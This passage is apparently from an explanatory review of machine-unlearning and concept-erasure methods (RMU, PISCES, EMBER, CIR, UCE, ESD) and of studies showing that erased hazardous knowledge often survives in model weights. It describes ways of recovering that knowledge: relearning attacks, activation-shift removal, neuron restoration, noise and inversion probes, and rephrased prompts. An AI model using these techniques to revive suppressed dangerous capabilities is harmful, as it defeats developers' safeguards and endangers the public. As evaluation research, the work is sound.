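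Because of the retain term, the edited model processes a question about baking bread almost as it did before. But it can fail on a harmless question that contains a hazardous word. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. The correct option was still there and the new one was irrelevant, but the RMU-edited model's accuracy collapsed. The edit evidently responds to certain words, largely regardless of what the question asks.

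RMU leaves most layers untouched, so any fact held in a later layer is still in the weights. It could remove the hazardous facts only if they lay in the few layers it trains and training overwrote them there. Li and colleagues tested models edited with CUT by training simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the activations at every layer. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, and Li and colleagues concluded that CUT does more than hide the knowledge. But the edit had already distorted the activations the classifiers read, so their failure can't rule out that the later weights still hold the facts.

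### Editing the weights that hold a concept

Another approach is to find the weights that encode a concept and change those alone. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called PISCES. It edits the banks of neurons inside each layer, which earlier research had linked to the recall of facts. The output of such a bank is a sum

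a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aᵢ measures how active neuron i is, and vᵢ is a fixed vector of weights that the neuron adds to the model's activations. Deleting every neuron connected with Harry Potter would be crude, since one neuron often serves several unrelated concepts and one concept is usually spread over many neurons.

PISCES therefore splits each vᵢ into finer parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The method interprets each feature by calculating which tokens the feature makes more or less likely in the model's output. If the goal is to erase knowledge of Harry Potter, a feature that mostly promotes words from the books is a candidate, and a person checks the final list. PISCES then selects the neurons in which such a feature is strong, changes the feature's value there, and rebuilds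 each neuron's vector from the edited features. It edits only these neurons because each reconstruction is slightly inexact and the errors add up.

The new value is negative rather than zero, so a neuron that used to promote the concept now suppresses it, much as ESD steers an image generator away from its target. This makes the concept less likely to appear, but a model that never learned about Harry Potter would have no such suppression.

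Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, from the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On open-ended questions, PISCES left Llama with 7.7 per cent of its original accuracy on the erased concept and 87.6 per cent on similar subjects. RMU did almost as well, leaving 8.3 and 86.7 per cent.

The gap was much wider in a relearning test, which retrained the models on text about the concept that left out the answers to the test questions. Accuracy on Llama returned to 65.4 per cent of the original with PISCES and 93.2 per cent with RMU. On Gemma, it returned to 51.5 per cent with PISCES and 52.1 per cent with MEMIT, an older fact-editing method. But MEMIT had kept only 38 per cent of the model's accuracy on similar subjects, compared with 84.1 per cent for PISCES.

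PISCES depends on the autoencoder having a clean feature for the concept. It worked well for baseball and golf but less well for uranium, for which the researchers found no clear features. This gap is worrying in a safety method because developers can't choose which dangerous subjects the autoencoder separates well.

### Erasing from the embeddings

Facts about a concept may also lie outside the neuron banks. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that erasure methods have overlooked the embeddings. The embeddings for "Hogwarts" and "wand" may share a direction that connects them to Harry Potter, which could help a model relearn the erased facts faster.

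Their method, EMBER (embedding erasure), collects the tokens in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It then approximates each token's embedding as a sum of shared features,

e ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₖzₖ

where each z is a direction and each y is that direction's share in the token. The method keeps only the largest 1 per cent of shares for each feature, so a feature belongs to a small group of tokens. It selects features that are much stronger in tokens found only in the concept's sentences, and a language model checks that those tokens fit the concept. Finally, it subtracts the selected features:

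new e = e − δ · (sum of the selected y·z terms)

With δ = 1, this removes exactly the part calculated to belong to the concept. Suslik and colleagues found that subtracting more than that often worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, EMBER changed at most 174 tokens per concept, about 0.14 per cent of the vocabulary.

The tests of EMBER, alone and combined with other methods, covered 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War, cannabis and pornography. One of the other methods, CRISP, trains the model to suppress features that are active on the concept's text. Another, SNMF, uses a similar factorisation to find features in the neuron banks and removes them from the weights. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

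| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

The two RMU rows are the most informative. After erasure, their scores are almost the same and both are slightly below chance, so the knowledge would seem equally absent from both models in an ordinary test. After relearning, the scores are 23 points apart. On Gemma, EMBER made less difference to RMU, reducing accuracy after relearning from 56 to 47 per cent.

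Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of this main comparison, even though two of them had helped develop it. They explain that it suppresses what the model writes in open-ended answers but does poorly on multiple-choice questions. A model that can't state a fact but can still pick it from a list has not lost it, so the low scores for PISCES suggest that the method conceals knowledge rather than removing it.

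EMBER also has drawbacks. In open-ended questions on Llama, adding it to RMU made the erasure slightly weaker, raising accuracy on the erased concepts from 4.2 to 8.1 per cent, though this was still far below the original model's 67.1 per cent. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. EMBER edits only English tokens, so Suslik and colleagues expect the concept to remain reachable through other languages. It also doesn't edit the separate matrix that turns the model's final activations into words, because even small edits there badly damaged the model's writing.

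PISCES and EMBER can remove a concept only if the search finds every place where the model stores it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that attention layers also seem to store some knowledge, and PISCES doesn't edit them. The best combination in the table still regained 6 points, which suggests that some trace of the concepts remained. Most of the 18 concepts also have much clearer boundaries than knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack.

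### Filtering each update

A developer can look for what a harmful concept shares with other knowledge and leave that alone, rather than searching for the concept itself. Sondej and Yang (2025) take this approach in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They attribute the weakness of earlier methods to updates that damage general abilities, because later fine-tuning on related text repairs those abilities and restores the erased facts along with them.

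Sondej and Yang give the example sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing that fact, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the tendency to put an answer after "is". By their measure, training a small Llama model against this sentence weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as much as it weakened the sentence about France.

A weight update that erases one fact can also damage others. For a given layer, the update is roughly the product of the incoming activation a and a gradient g, so its effect on an input with activation x is proportional to a·x, the sum of the products of their entries. Suppose the target fact has activation (3, 1) and a harmless fact has (3, 0), where the first number represents what all such sentences share. An ordinary update affects the target by 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 and the harmless fact by 3×3 = 9.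 If the method first deletes the shared part, a becomes (0, 1), and the update affects the target by 1 and the harmless fact by 0. Erasing the target then takes more steps, but they no longer damage the harmless fact.

Real activations have thousands of entries, so CIR finds the shared part statistically. It calculates the average activation over the forget set and then the principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most. It subtracts the average direction and 24 of these components:

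a′ = a − (a·m)m

a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ (a′·cᵢ)cᵢ

where m is the average direction, scaled to length 1, and the cᵢ are the components. CIR treats the gradients in the same way, with 36 components, and builds the update from what is left. The assumption is that whatever is common across many texts is irrelevant to the particular fact.

CIR can use different losses to determine what to unlearn. When Sondej and Yang trained only on the final probabilities, the model stopped producing the hazardous answers but could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Training on the outputs of the neuron banks prevented the model from either producing or recognising the answers. The loss they chose makes each of these outputs on hazardous text perpendicular to its original value.

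Researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with selected WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. After the erasure, they ran a relearning test, training the model on other facts from the same subject and then measuring its accuracy on the questions. CIR reduced this accuracy by over 30 times as much as the best baseline, Circuit Breakers, which disrupts activations without filtering the updates. Erasing each fact took less than three seconds on one graphics processor.

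CIR's thirtyfold advantage over Circuit Breakers looks large partly because Circuit Breakers had almost no reduction in accuracy left after relearning. The largest possible fall, from 100 per cent to the 25 expected from guessing, is 75 points, so Circuit Breakers kept a reduction of at most about 2.5 points. Sondej and Yang also claim that CIR does 30 times less damage to general performance, but that figure largely reflects their stopping rules. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent, but allowed the baselines a rise of 3 per cent. When they tested the baselines at the stricter limit, none reduced accuracy by more than one point.

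The evidence for the underlying explanation comes from 50 erasure runs. In each run, relearning reversed most of the reduction made after general performance began to suffer, but the reduction made before that point lasted. The 0.1 per cent limit was found by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or subjects.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) arrives at a similar diagnosis for RMU. Its analysis finds that RMU's changes lie largely along the dominant directions of the activations, where further training can easily reverse them. Its modified version, RMU-MCU, removes those directions from the activation before computing the forget loss:

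Σₜ ‖P(hₜ) − c·u‖²

Here P keeps only the minor components, so unlearning acts on directions that further training is less likely to restore.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR more narrowly than Li and colleagues tested CUT. Li and colleagues wanted to erase a whole field from limited samples, so they trained on papers and documents without access to the test questions. Sondej and Yang wrote three sentences for each WMDP question, stating the fact it tests, and used those as the forget set. CIR may well remove the facts on such a list, but removing a field of hazardous knowledge would also require removing dangerous facts that nobody had listed. Sondej and Yang consider the shortage of good forget data a major obstacle, since experts would have to write it and publishing it would be a security risk.

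## Does an erased image generator still hold the concept?

After an edit such as UCE or ESD, the ability to draw the erased concept may survive in the weights. Researchers test for this with probes, which try to bring the concept back by some route other than a plain request. If the erased concept is "church" and a probe produces an image of one, the result shows that the model and the probe together can draw a church. It is stronger evidence that the model kept the concept when the probe contributed less to the image.

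### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of what an erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the concept becomes unlikely whatever the input. Bayes' rule separates the two. For a picture x and a prompt c,

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

where P(x) is the probability that the model generates x without any prompt, and P(c | x) measures how well the prompt fits the picture. In classifier-free guidance, the estimate for an empty prompt plays the part of P(x), and the difference that the prompt makes plays the part of P(c | x). Avoidance alters the second factor and destruction lowers the first.

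Suppose a model draws a church in one of every 1,000 unprompted pictures, and the word "church" multiplies the odds by 100,000, so that about 99 per cent of prompted pictures show a church. An avoidance method might cut the multiplier to 1. The prompt would then produce a church one time in 1,000, but any other input as strong as the old prompt would restore the 99 per cent. A destruction method might instead cut the unprompted rate to one in a billion, so that even an input that strong would produce a church only about once in 10,000 pictures. Even this would not prove that the concept was removed, because a network may hold information about things it almost never draws.

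### What the probes recovered

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three painting styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE and both versions of ESD, they included four others:

- RECE repeats a UCE-style edit on text vectors that still produce the concept.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them.
- Gradient ascent trains the noise predictor to do badly on pictures of the concept.
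- Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.

Two of the probes give the erased model visual context. In the inpainting probe, it fills in the missing centre of a picture of the target concept. In the completion probe, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model does the rest. If the concept were gone, the erased model should complete the picture with something else.

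Another probe keeps the original prompt but adds extra random noise at each step, so that the unfinished picture can stray from its usual path. A model that had lost the concept of a church would still not produce one. Classifier guidance uses a small separate network that learns to recognise the concept in unfinished pictures and pushes each step towards it. Without any knowledge of the concept, the model should produce a poor imitation at best. A further probe uses textual inversion, an existing technique that learns a new text vector from pictures of the target while the model's weights stay fixed.

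The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in the results that Lu and colleagues obtained for six of the methods.

| Method | Learned text vector | Inpainting | Completion after 5 steps | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Guidance and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 69.1% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
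| RECE | 58.2% | 68.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 63.8% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 61.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

UCE and ESD-x failed every probe. The extra-noise figures are lower than most of the others but the hardest to explain away, because random noise contains no information about churches. With the usual sampler, which adds no noise during generation, these models produced the target close to 0 per cent of the time. Standard samplers that add some noise already brought it back in about 17 per cent of pictures for UCE and 20 per cent for ESD-x. Lu and colleagues conclude that such models still encode the concept and only weakly guide generation away from it.

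Gradient ascent stayed below 5 per cent on every probe in the table except inpainting. STEREO did nearly as well until the researchers combined guidance with noise. This robustness came with lower accuracy on unrelated concepts, about 52 per cent for both methods compared with 75 per cent for UCE. Task Vector withstood learned text vectors but not classifier guidance, which shows the risk of relying on a single test. RECE held adversarial prompts to 7.2 per cent but still completed more than a third of the half-made pictures correctly.

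The methods hardly differ in the inpainting column. A picture with its centre missing still shows the object's edges and surroundings, which may be enough for the classifier to recognise the object whatever the model puts in the gap.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what replaces an erased concept. They prompted models at successive stages of erasure with the concept's name. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the concept gradually degraded into a neighbouring one. Under ESD, the pictures changed abruptly and became as varied as those from an empty prompt. These results fit the two accounts, and nothing in the procedure could have supplied the concept. But the evidence is indirect, because a gradual decline in the pictures doesn't show what is left in the weights.

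### Descriptions that never name the concept

A user can also get around an erased name by describing the thing. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) built a benchmark of 206 concepts, covering objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and brand logos. They had ChatGPT write synonyms, short descriptions and long descriptions that avoid each concept's name, and had people check that these made sense. Most of the five erasure methods they tested were noticeably worse at suppressing a concept when the prompt described it without naming it. For example, after "dog" was erased, a description of a loyal companion with a wagging tail still produced a dog.

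The explanation is the same as for the jeeps that survive the erasure of "car". The prompt reaches the cross-attention layers as text vectors that the edit may barely affect. Translated prompts and the names of particular breeds can also produce an erased concept this way.

How much a recovery proves depends on how much of the concept the description specifies. The dog description mentions a tail and a temperament, so a model never trained on dogs would probably draw some other animal. For Converse shoes, Wei and colleagues describe black canvas high-tops with a star in a circle. A model that could draw shoes and stars could produce most of that without having been trained on the brand. Their prompt for Van Gogh likewise lists sunflowers, cypresses and thick brushwork. Recovering the dog is therefore better evidence of suppression than recovering the shoes or the painter's style.

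### Learned vectors and inverted pictures

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of input: text prompts, learned text vectors and inverted pictures. Inversion, a common step in image editing, runs the denoising process backwards to find the noise from which the model would generate a given picture. The study tested ESD, UCE and Receler, the adversarially trained method, on ten everyday categories such as airplanes and cats. It used an object detector to measure the reproduction rate, the share of generated pictures that contained the erased concept. The original model's rate for plain prompts was 96.1 per cent.

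| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Text vector learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Text vector learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Picture inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

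Without adversarial training, reproduction exceeds 90 per cent in both settings where the tester has the erased model's weights. Receler's adversarial training clearly helps against adversarial prompts and learned vectors, but not against an inverted picture, where its reproduction rate is as high as the others'. The training searched for text vectors that restore the concept, and inversion doesn't go through the text.

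Weng and colleagues take these results to mean that current methods disrupt the link between words and pictures without fully erasing the concept. The results for learned vectors give this view some support. A vector learned on the original model works less than half the time on models erased with ESD and UCE, but one learned on the erased model itself almost always works, so the edited weights still respond to a suitable input.

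The inversion figures are much weaker evidence. Inversion runs the generation process backwards from a picture to noise, then forwards again. With small enough steps, an empty prompt and the same network in both directions, it would return the original picture whatever the network had learned. A model never trained on airplanes could reproduce one this way, because the noise already encodes that particular airplane. The empty prompt also explains UCE's 95.2 per cent in the other inversion setting. UCE changes how the model handles the target's text vectors, which an empty prompt doesn't use, so the edited model behaves much like the original.

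The same researchers propose a repair called IRECE, which intervenes at one early step of image generation. It uses cross-attention maps to find the region of the unfinished picture that corresponds to the erased concept, and replaces that region with fresh noise before the erased model continues. In the hardest inversion setting, this reduced reproduction of the concept from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 for Receler and from 94.9 to 54.4 for UCE, while the rest of each picture stayed largely intact. The size of the drop suggests that much of the concept had been entering through the noise. However, about a third to a half of the pictures still show the concept, and anyone with the weights can run the model without IRECE.

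### Training the concept back in

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) briefly fine-tuned models edited with UCE and ESD in two ways to see whether the erasure could be reversed. One used DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that ties a made-up word to a handful of reference pictures, in this case of the erased concept. The other reversed ESD's training target, so the model learned to move towards the concept instead of away from it. After minimal training, erased concepts often reappeared with substantial visual fidelity, and Liu and Zhang conclude that UCE and ESD suppress concepts without eliminating them.

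The conclusion may be right, but DreamBooth alone can't establish it. People use DreamBooth to teach a model things it has never seen, such as their own pet, so it should also succeed on a model that has lost the concept. Recovery would count as evidence of suppression if the erased model needed fewer pictures or less training than a model without the concept.

The reversed version of ESD seems to avoid this problem because it uses no pictures, but its training target has to come from some model's response to the concept's name. In a model fully trained with ESD, that response points away from the concept, so strengthening it would not bring the concept back. If the target comes from the original model instead, as the notation in *Erased or Dormant?* seems to suggest, the test copies the concept from the original model into the erased one.

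Liu and Zhang also offer a formal criterion, under which an erasure has failed if a small change to the weights, together with a changed prompt, gives the concept any probability above zero. The criterion makes sense for a safety measure, since users of a published model can make small changes. But it is too strict as a test of removal, because a model that had never encountered the concept might also fail.

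### Telling recovery from teaching

The most direct control is to repeat the probe on a model trained without the concept. If a model trained without churches still produces one, the probe can supply the concept itself. The main comparisons in these studies are instead with the original model, other erased models or random interventions.

Using a model that never saw the concept as a control would mean training a whole image generator for each concept. Keeping a concept out of the training data is also difficult, as CommonCanvas's ability to draw Mickey Mouse shows. A control that takes less compute would borrow the idea behind TOFU's fictitious authors, by testing whether the probe makes the unedited model draw an invented object that no model can have seen. Textual inversion would probably often succeed, because its purpose is to add new concepts from a few reference pictures. A high score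 for a learned vector is therefore ambiguous until someone compares it with the score for an unseen object.

If the probes used by Lu and colleagues could supply a concept to any model, they should have restored it after gradient ascent as well as after UCE. Combined guidance and noise recovered 75.6 per cent after UCE but only 4.1 per cent after gradient ascent, so the UCE model must have contributed something that the other lacked. That may have been the concept itself or just the ability to draw well, because gradient ascent had also damaged the model's drawing of unrelated things, and a model that draws badly will fail any probe.

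In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's activations for matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the difference into features. They selected a few dozen features that respond to the concept in the original model but less so after erasure. They then added the original values of those features to the erased model's activations while it was generating. As a control, they added the same values to an equal number of other features.

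After UCE, the chosen features brought back a cat in 76 per cent of pictures and a bicycle in 100 per cent, while random features brought back neither. Across the five methods tested on nudity, the chosen features recovered it in 48 to 77 per cent of pictures and random features in at most 6 per cent. Most art styles and copyrighted characters showed little recovery. Monet's style did not return after any of the six methods, but Seurat's returned in 94 per cent of pictures after ESD-x. These rates are somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and reported the stronger result. The detector also accepted some pictures that had only the texture or parts of the target.

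The results with random features show that not every disturbance of that size undoes the erasure, but the chosen features may still have brought information about cats from the original model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the erased model responds to the direction they supplied. Repeating the test on a model trained without cats would not easily settle the question, because separately trained networks develop different features and the borrowed values might mean nothing there. The zeros for Monet are also inconclusive, because another direction or a larger change might have restored the style.

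*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) covers nine erasure methods and six concepts. It works backward from a picture of an erased concept to the starting noise, then measures whether the model can reproduce the picture from that noise and how likely the noise is. A generator normally starts from random numbers that follow a bell curve. If the model could not draw a church and the noise had to supply it, the noise might be unlikely under that curve. The recovered noise was highly likely, and several different starting points could produce the same picture. Rusanovsky takes these results as a sign that information about the concept persists.

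This check is useful but incomplete. For a starting array z of independent random numbers, the log-likelihood is a constant minus ½‖z‖², so it depends only on the overall size of the numbers, not on their arrangement. Noise of ordinary size can still be arranged to encode a church. The likelihood would be more informative if compared with the same measurement for pictures of something the model had never seen.

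The evidence that UCE and ESD-x only suppress the concept holds however these disputes are settled, because extra noise and the original prompt are enough to bring it back. Gradient ascent and STEREO are harder to judge. They withstood most probes, but a failed probe can mean that the concept is gone, that the search missed it, or that the model has become worse at generating images in general. A relearning test could help distinguish these explanations if it compared the erased model with one that was never trained on the concept but generates everything else equally well.

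## Does an erased language model still hold the knowledge?

Language models allow a cleaner relearning test than image generators because much of their stored knowledge is separate facts. Training on a photograph of one church can teach a model what churches in general look like, but one person's birthday can't be used to infer anyone else's. Researchers can therefore retrain an erased model on some of the facts it should have lost, then test it on others that can't be inferred from them.

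### Retraining on some facts and testing the rest

In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a test of whether a model still holds knowledge that a developer has tried to erase. They discuss it in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. Suppose a developer tries to erase 1,000 people's birthdays from a model, and the model then does no better than guessing. A tester retrains it on 800 of the birthdays and asks about the other 200. If the erasure removed all 1,000, the model will learn the 800 but still have to guess the other 200. If it gets most of the 200 right, they must still have been in its weights.

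A basic result in information theory explains why. Let W be the erased model's weights, A the facts in the retraining data, B the facts that the tester holds back, and W′ the weights after retraining. Then

I(W′; B) ≤ I(W, A; B)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Retraining computes W′ from W, A and some random choices, and no computation can add information about B that its inputs lack. If W and A together contain none, the right-hand side is zero and the retrained model can only guess. DreamBooth offers no such guarantee for image generators, because its reference pictures show the target itself.

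A high score on the held-back facts proves that the erased weights contained information about them, but a low score may only mean that retraining failed to recover it. Retraining on some facts is a sensible way to look for other suppressed facts because a single change often blocks a whole subject. RMU, for instance, pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards one arbitrary point. Training that undoes this for some facts is likely to undo it for the others.

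Deeb and Roger tested several erasure methods on four sets of facts, including RMU and gradient difference. Another method, which they call random incorrect answer, turns the wrong options for each question into plain statements and trains the model on them. The erasure data contained every fact the model was supposed to lose, though not in the multiple-choice format of the final test. This made erasure easier than it would be for a developer who has only a sample of the facts in a dangerous field. Even so, retraining recovered 88 per cent of the original accuracy on facts learned in pre-training, according to the paper's abstract.

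The 88 per cent figure is a share of the original model's accuracy, so it overstates how much knowledge returned, because a model that guesses also gets some answers right. If the original model scored 80 per cent on a four-option test, 88 per cent of that would be about 70. Guessing would score 25, so the model would have regained about 83 per cent of the 55 points between guessing and the original score, which is still most of the knowledge.

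In a real field, the held-back facts are rarely independent of the others. A model that relearns 800 facts about network security may get better at ruling out silly answers to questions about the other 200. Invented facts avoid this problem, but a model has to learn them in an extra round of fine-tuning, as it did for one of the four sets. According to the same abstract, tests on facts learned this way may make an erasure look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pre-training. Researchers therefore have to choose between facts that are certainly independent and facts that a model learned in the normal way, though recovering both kinds is stronger evidence that the model still holds the knowledge than recovering either alone.

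Another experiment included a control missing from the image studies, a model that had never learned the ability. Researchers trained this model, called the oracle, without the data they wanted forgotten, and trained a second model on all the data. They then fine-tuned the second model to copy the oracle's output probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on the missing ability, the second model learned it much faster, an advantage that came from its weights and had not shown in its ordinary answers.

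This is a problem for any test that measures only outputs, even a demanding one. On TOFU, the set of invented authors, NPO passed a statistical comparison with a model retrained without the erased authors. The copy in this experiment would presumably do well on it too. Removal requires the erased model to match the right reference model both in its outputs and in how it responds to further training.

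### Two ways of marking the same exam

A larger study from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, followed in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested publicly downloadable checkpoints (saved versions of models) from several families of unlearning methods. There were 23 checkpoints, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The study used WMDP-cyber, the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in the 3,668-question benchmark by Li and colleagues.

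The usual way to mark such a test is to show the model four options labelled A to D and see which letter it makes most probable. By this measure, the unlearned models seemed to have forgotten. Their accuracy fell towards chance while their general performance held up. The researchers then marked the questions without the letters, by comparing the probability that a model gave to the wording of each answer. For an answer made up of several tokens, this is

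log P(answer) = Σⱼ log p(tokenⱼ | question and earlier tokens)

In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

The two scores can differ because, to choose a letter, the model has to work out the answer, match it to one of the options and produce that option's letter. An edit that disturbs any of these steps lowers the score, even if it leaves the fact intact.

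Ranking an answer first among four is also much easier than writing it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and each wrong answer one in ten million. The right answer ranks first, but a user who asked the question would almost certainly get something else, perhaps nonsense. The count of 14 is therefore evidence that information survived, but much weaker evidence that the models would help anyone. Infobae notes that the study did not test whether the models could assist with a real cyberattack.

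The count could overstate how much knowledge survives, because some right answers can be picked out from their wording. A model trained without any cybersecurity text would also rank some right answers first, and its score would be a better baseline than 25 per cent, especially as the researchers looked only at questions that the original model got right. The count could also be too low, because a model that ranked the right answer first on 45 per cent of those questions would fall outside the 14 despite being well above chance. A method with many public checkpoints is counted several times, so the result doesn't mean that 14 out of every 23 unlearning methods fail.

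### Disrupting the calculation

Shone and Dunlap also looked for the internal changes that had lowered the models' scores. They examined what each individual neuron adds to the model's activations, rather than using the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The methods that scored best on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden change in behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input, in this case cybersecurity text. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on such text but stayed weakly active on other text. Their output acts as noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer.

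Noise can do this without deleting anything, as a small example shows. Language models commonly rescale the activation vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. If the part of the vector with information about the answer has length 10, and the overactive neurons add a vector of length 100 at right angles to it, the total length becomes about 100. After rescaling, the useful part points in the same direction but is only a tenth as large as it would have been without the noise. Later layers therefore receive a weak signal about the answer mixed with a strong, unrelated one.

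Researchers had seen signs of this two years earlier. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), Arditi and Chughtai found that RMU floods a model's activations with a "junk" direction when the model reads hazardous text. Blocking that direction mostly restored the model's ability to write coherently about hazardous subjects. But coherent writing doesn't prove that the model still has the facts, and the newer study has better evidence on that point.

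凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, gives figures for two methods, K-FADE and CUT. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When the researchers removed only that shift, the share of questions on which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

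This is hard to explain unless the models still held the facts. The correction was the same for every question, so it could not have supplied the right choice among four answers each time. If this is the same CUT that Li and colleagues tested, the classifiers they trained on its activations also seem more likely to have failed because of noise than because the knowledge was missing. If the starting figures of 32 to 47 per cent refer to the same questions as the headline count, these models were not among the 14, so 14 would be an underestimate.

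The researchers also restored individual neurons to their state before unlearning. One of the models has about 460,000 neurons, and in some checkpoints restoring a few dozen was enough for lost answers to rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, according to Infobae.

Here the restored neurons come from the original model, just as researchers added its features to erased image generators. But a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain a whole collection of cybersecurity facts, so the rest of the network must have kept most of the information. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons. According to 凤凰网, deleting one fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts in their tests.

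Those tests on single facts also suggest what losing a fact looks like. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez. It had lost the specific answer but could still use the remaining clues, which pointed to a famous Latin American author. Something similar happened in the image generators where an erased concept gradually turned into a neighbouring one. An unlearned model that still ranks the original answer first has not changed in this way.

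### Suppressing the answer near the output

In models edited with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the answer seems to form in the middle layers and then become less likely than another answer shortly before the output. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and TAR trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it.

This fits how gradient ascent and NPO train. Their losses depend only on the final probabilities, and the quickest way to lower those may be to change the steps just before them. Nothing in the loss rewards breaking the earlier steps that retrieve the fact. Sondej and Yang had found the same weakness when they tried this kind of loss in CIR.

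Late suppression is also less selective. It relies on neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, and 凤凰网 reports that unlearning made them 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times with TAR. It therefore also damages performance on harmless text. Methods that disrupt the calculation only when hazardous text appears avoid much of this damage, so they score better on a benchmark that also measures general ability.

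### Why the standard test favours hiding

A benchmark such as WMDP-cyber includes a collection of documents for the model to forget and a set of questions about the whole subject. Many of the facts in the questions may not appear in the documents. To score well, a method has to make the model fail on those facts too, without reducing its accuracy on other subjects.

A network can do well on the tests by learning to detect the hazardous subject. If any text about cybersecurity disrupts its processing, it will fail on facts both inside and outside the forget set (the documents chosen for erasure), and it will still answer questions about history. A method that deleted only the facts in those documents would leave the others in place and score worse. Infobae reports that the researchers think a method that truly removed the information might not do well on current tests, partly because hazardous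 knowledge is connected to other subjects. They doubt that a finished model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge outside the forget set, and suggest separating such material during training instead.

Erasure may work better for facts that a developer can list. CIR held up much better than rival methods when its forget set stated the facts behind each test question. But Deeb and Roger's methods also had complete lists, and most of the accuracy still came back, so a complete list is not enough by itself. For a whole field, a developer has no complete list, and no method reliably generalises from a partial one by deleting knowledge rather than detecting it.

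### How much can prompts recover?

All these tests need access to a model's probabilities, activations or weights. Most commercial chatbot users can only type questions and read the replies. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden* (2026) describes a controlled study of what users can recover this way. The researchers applied six unlearning methods to facts from TOFU, then reworded the questions and used prompts designed to draw out the erased answers.

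In standard tests, the models appeared to have forgotten. But for the methods that fine-tune the model, between 72.8 and 84.3 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 87.5 per cent on a model without any unlearning. The best of these methods therefore lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points, and the worst by about three.

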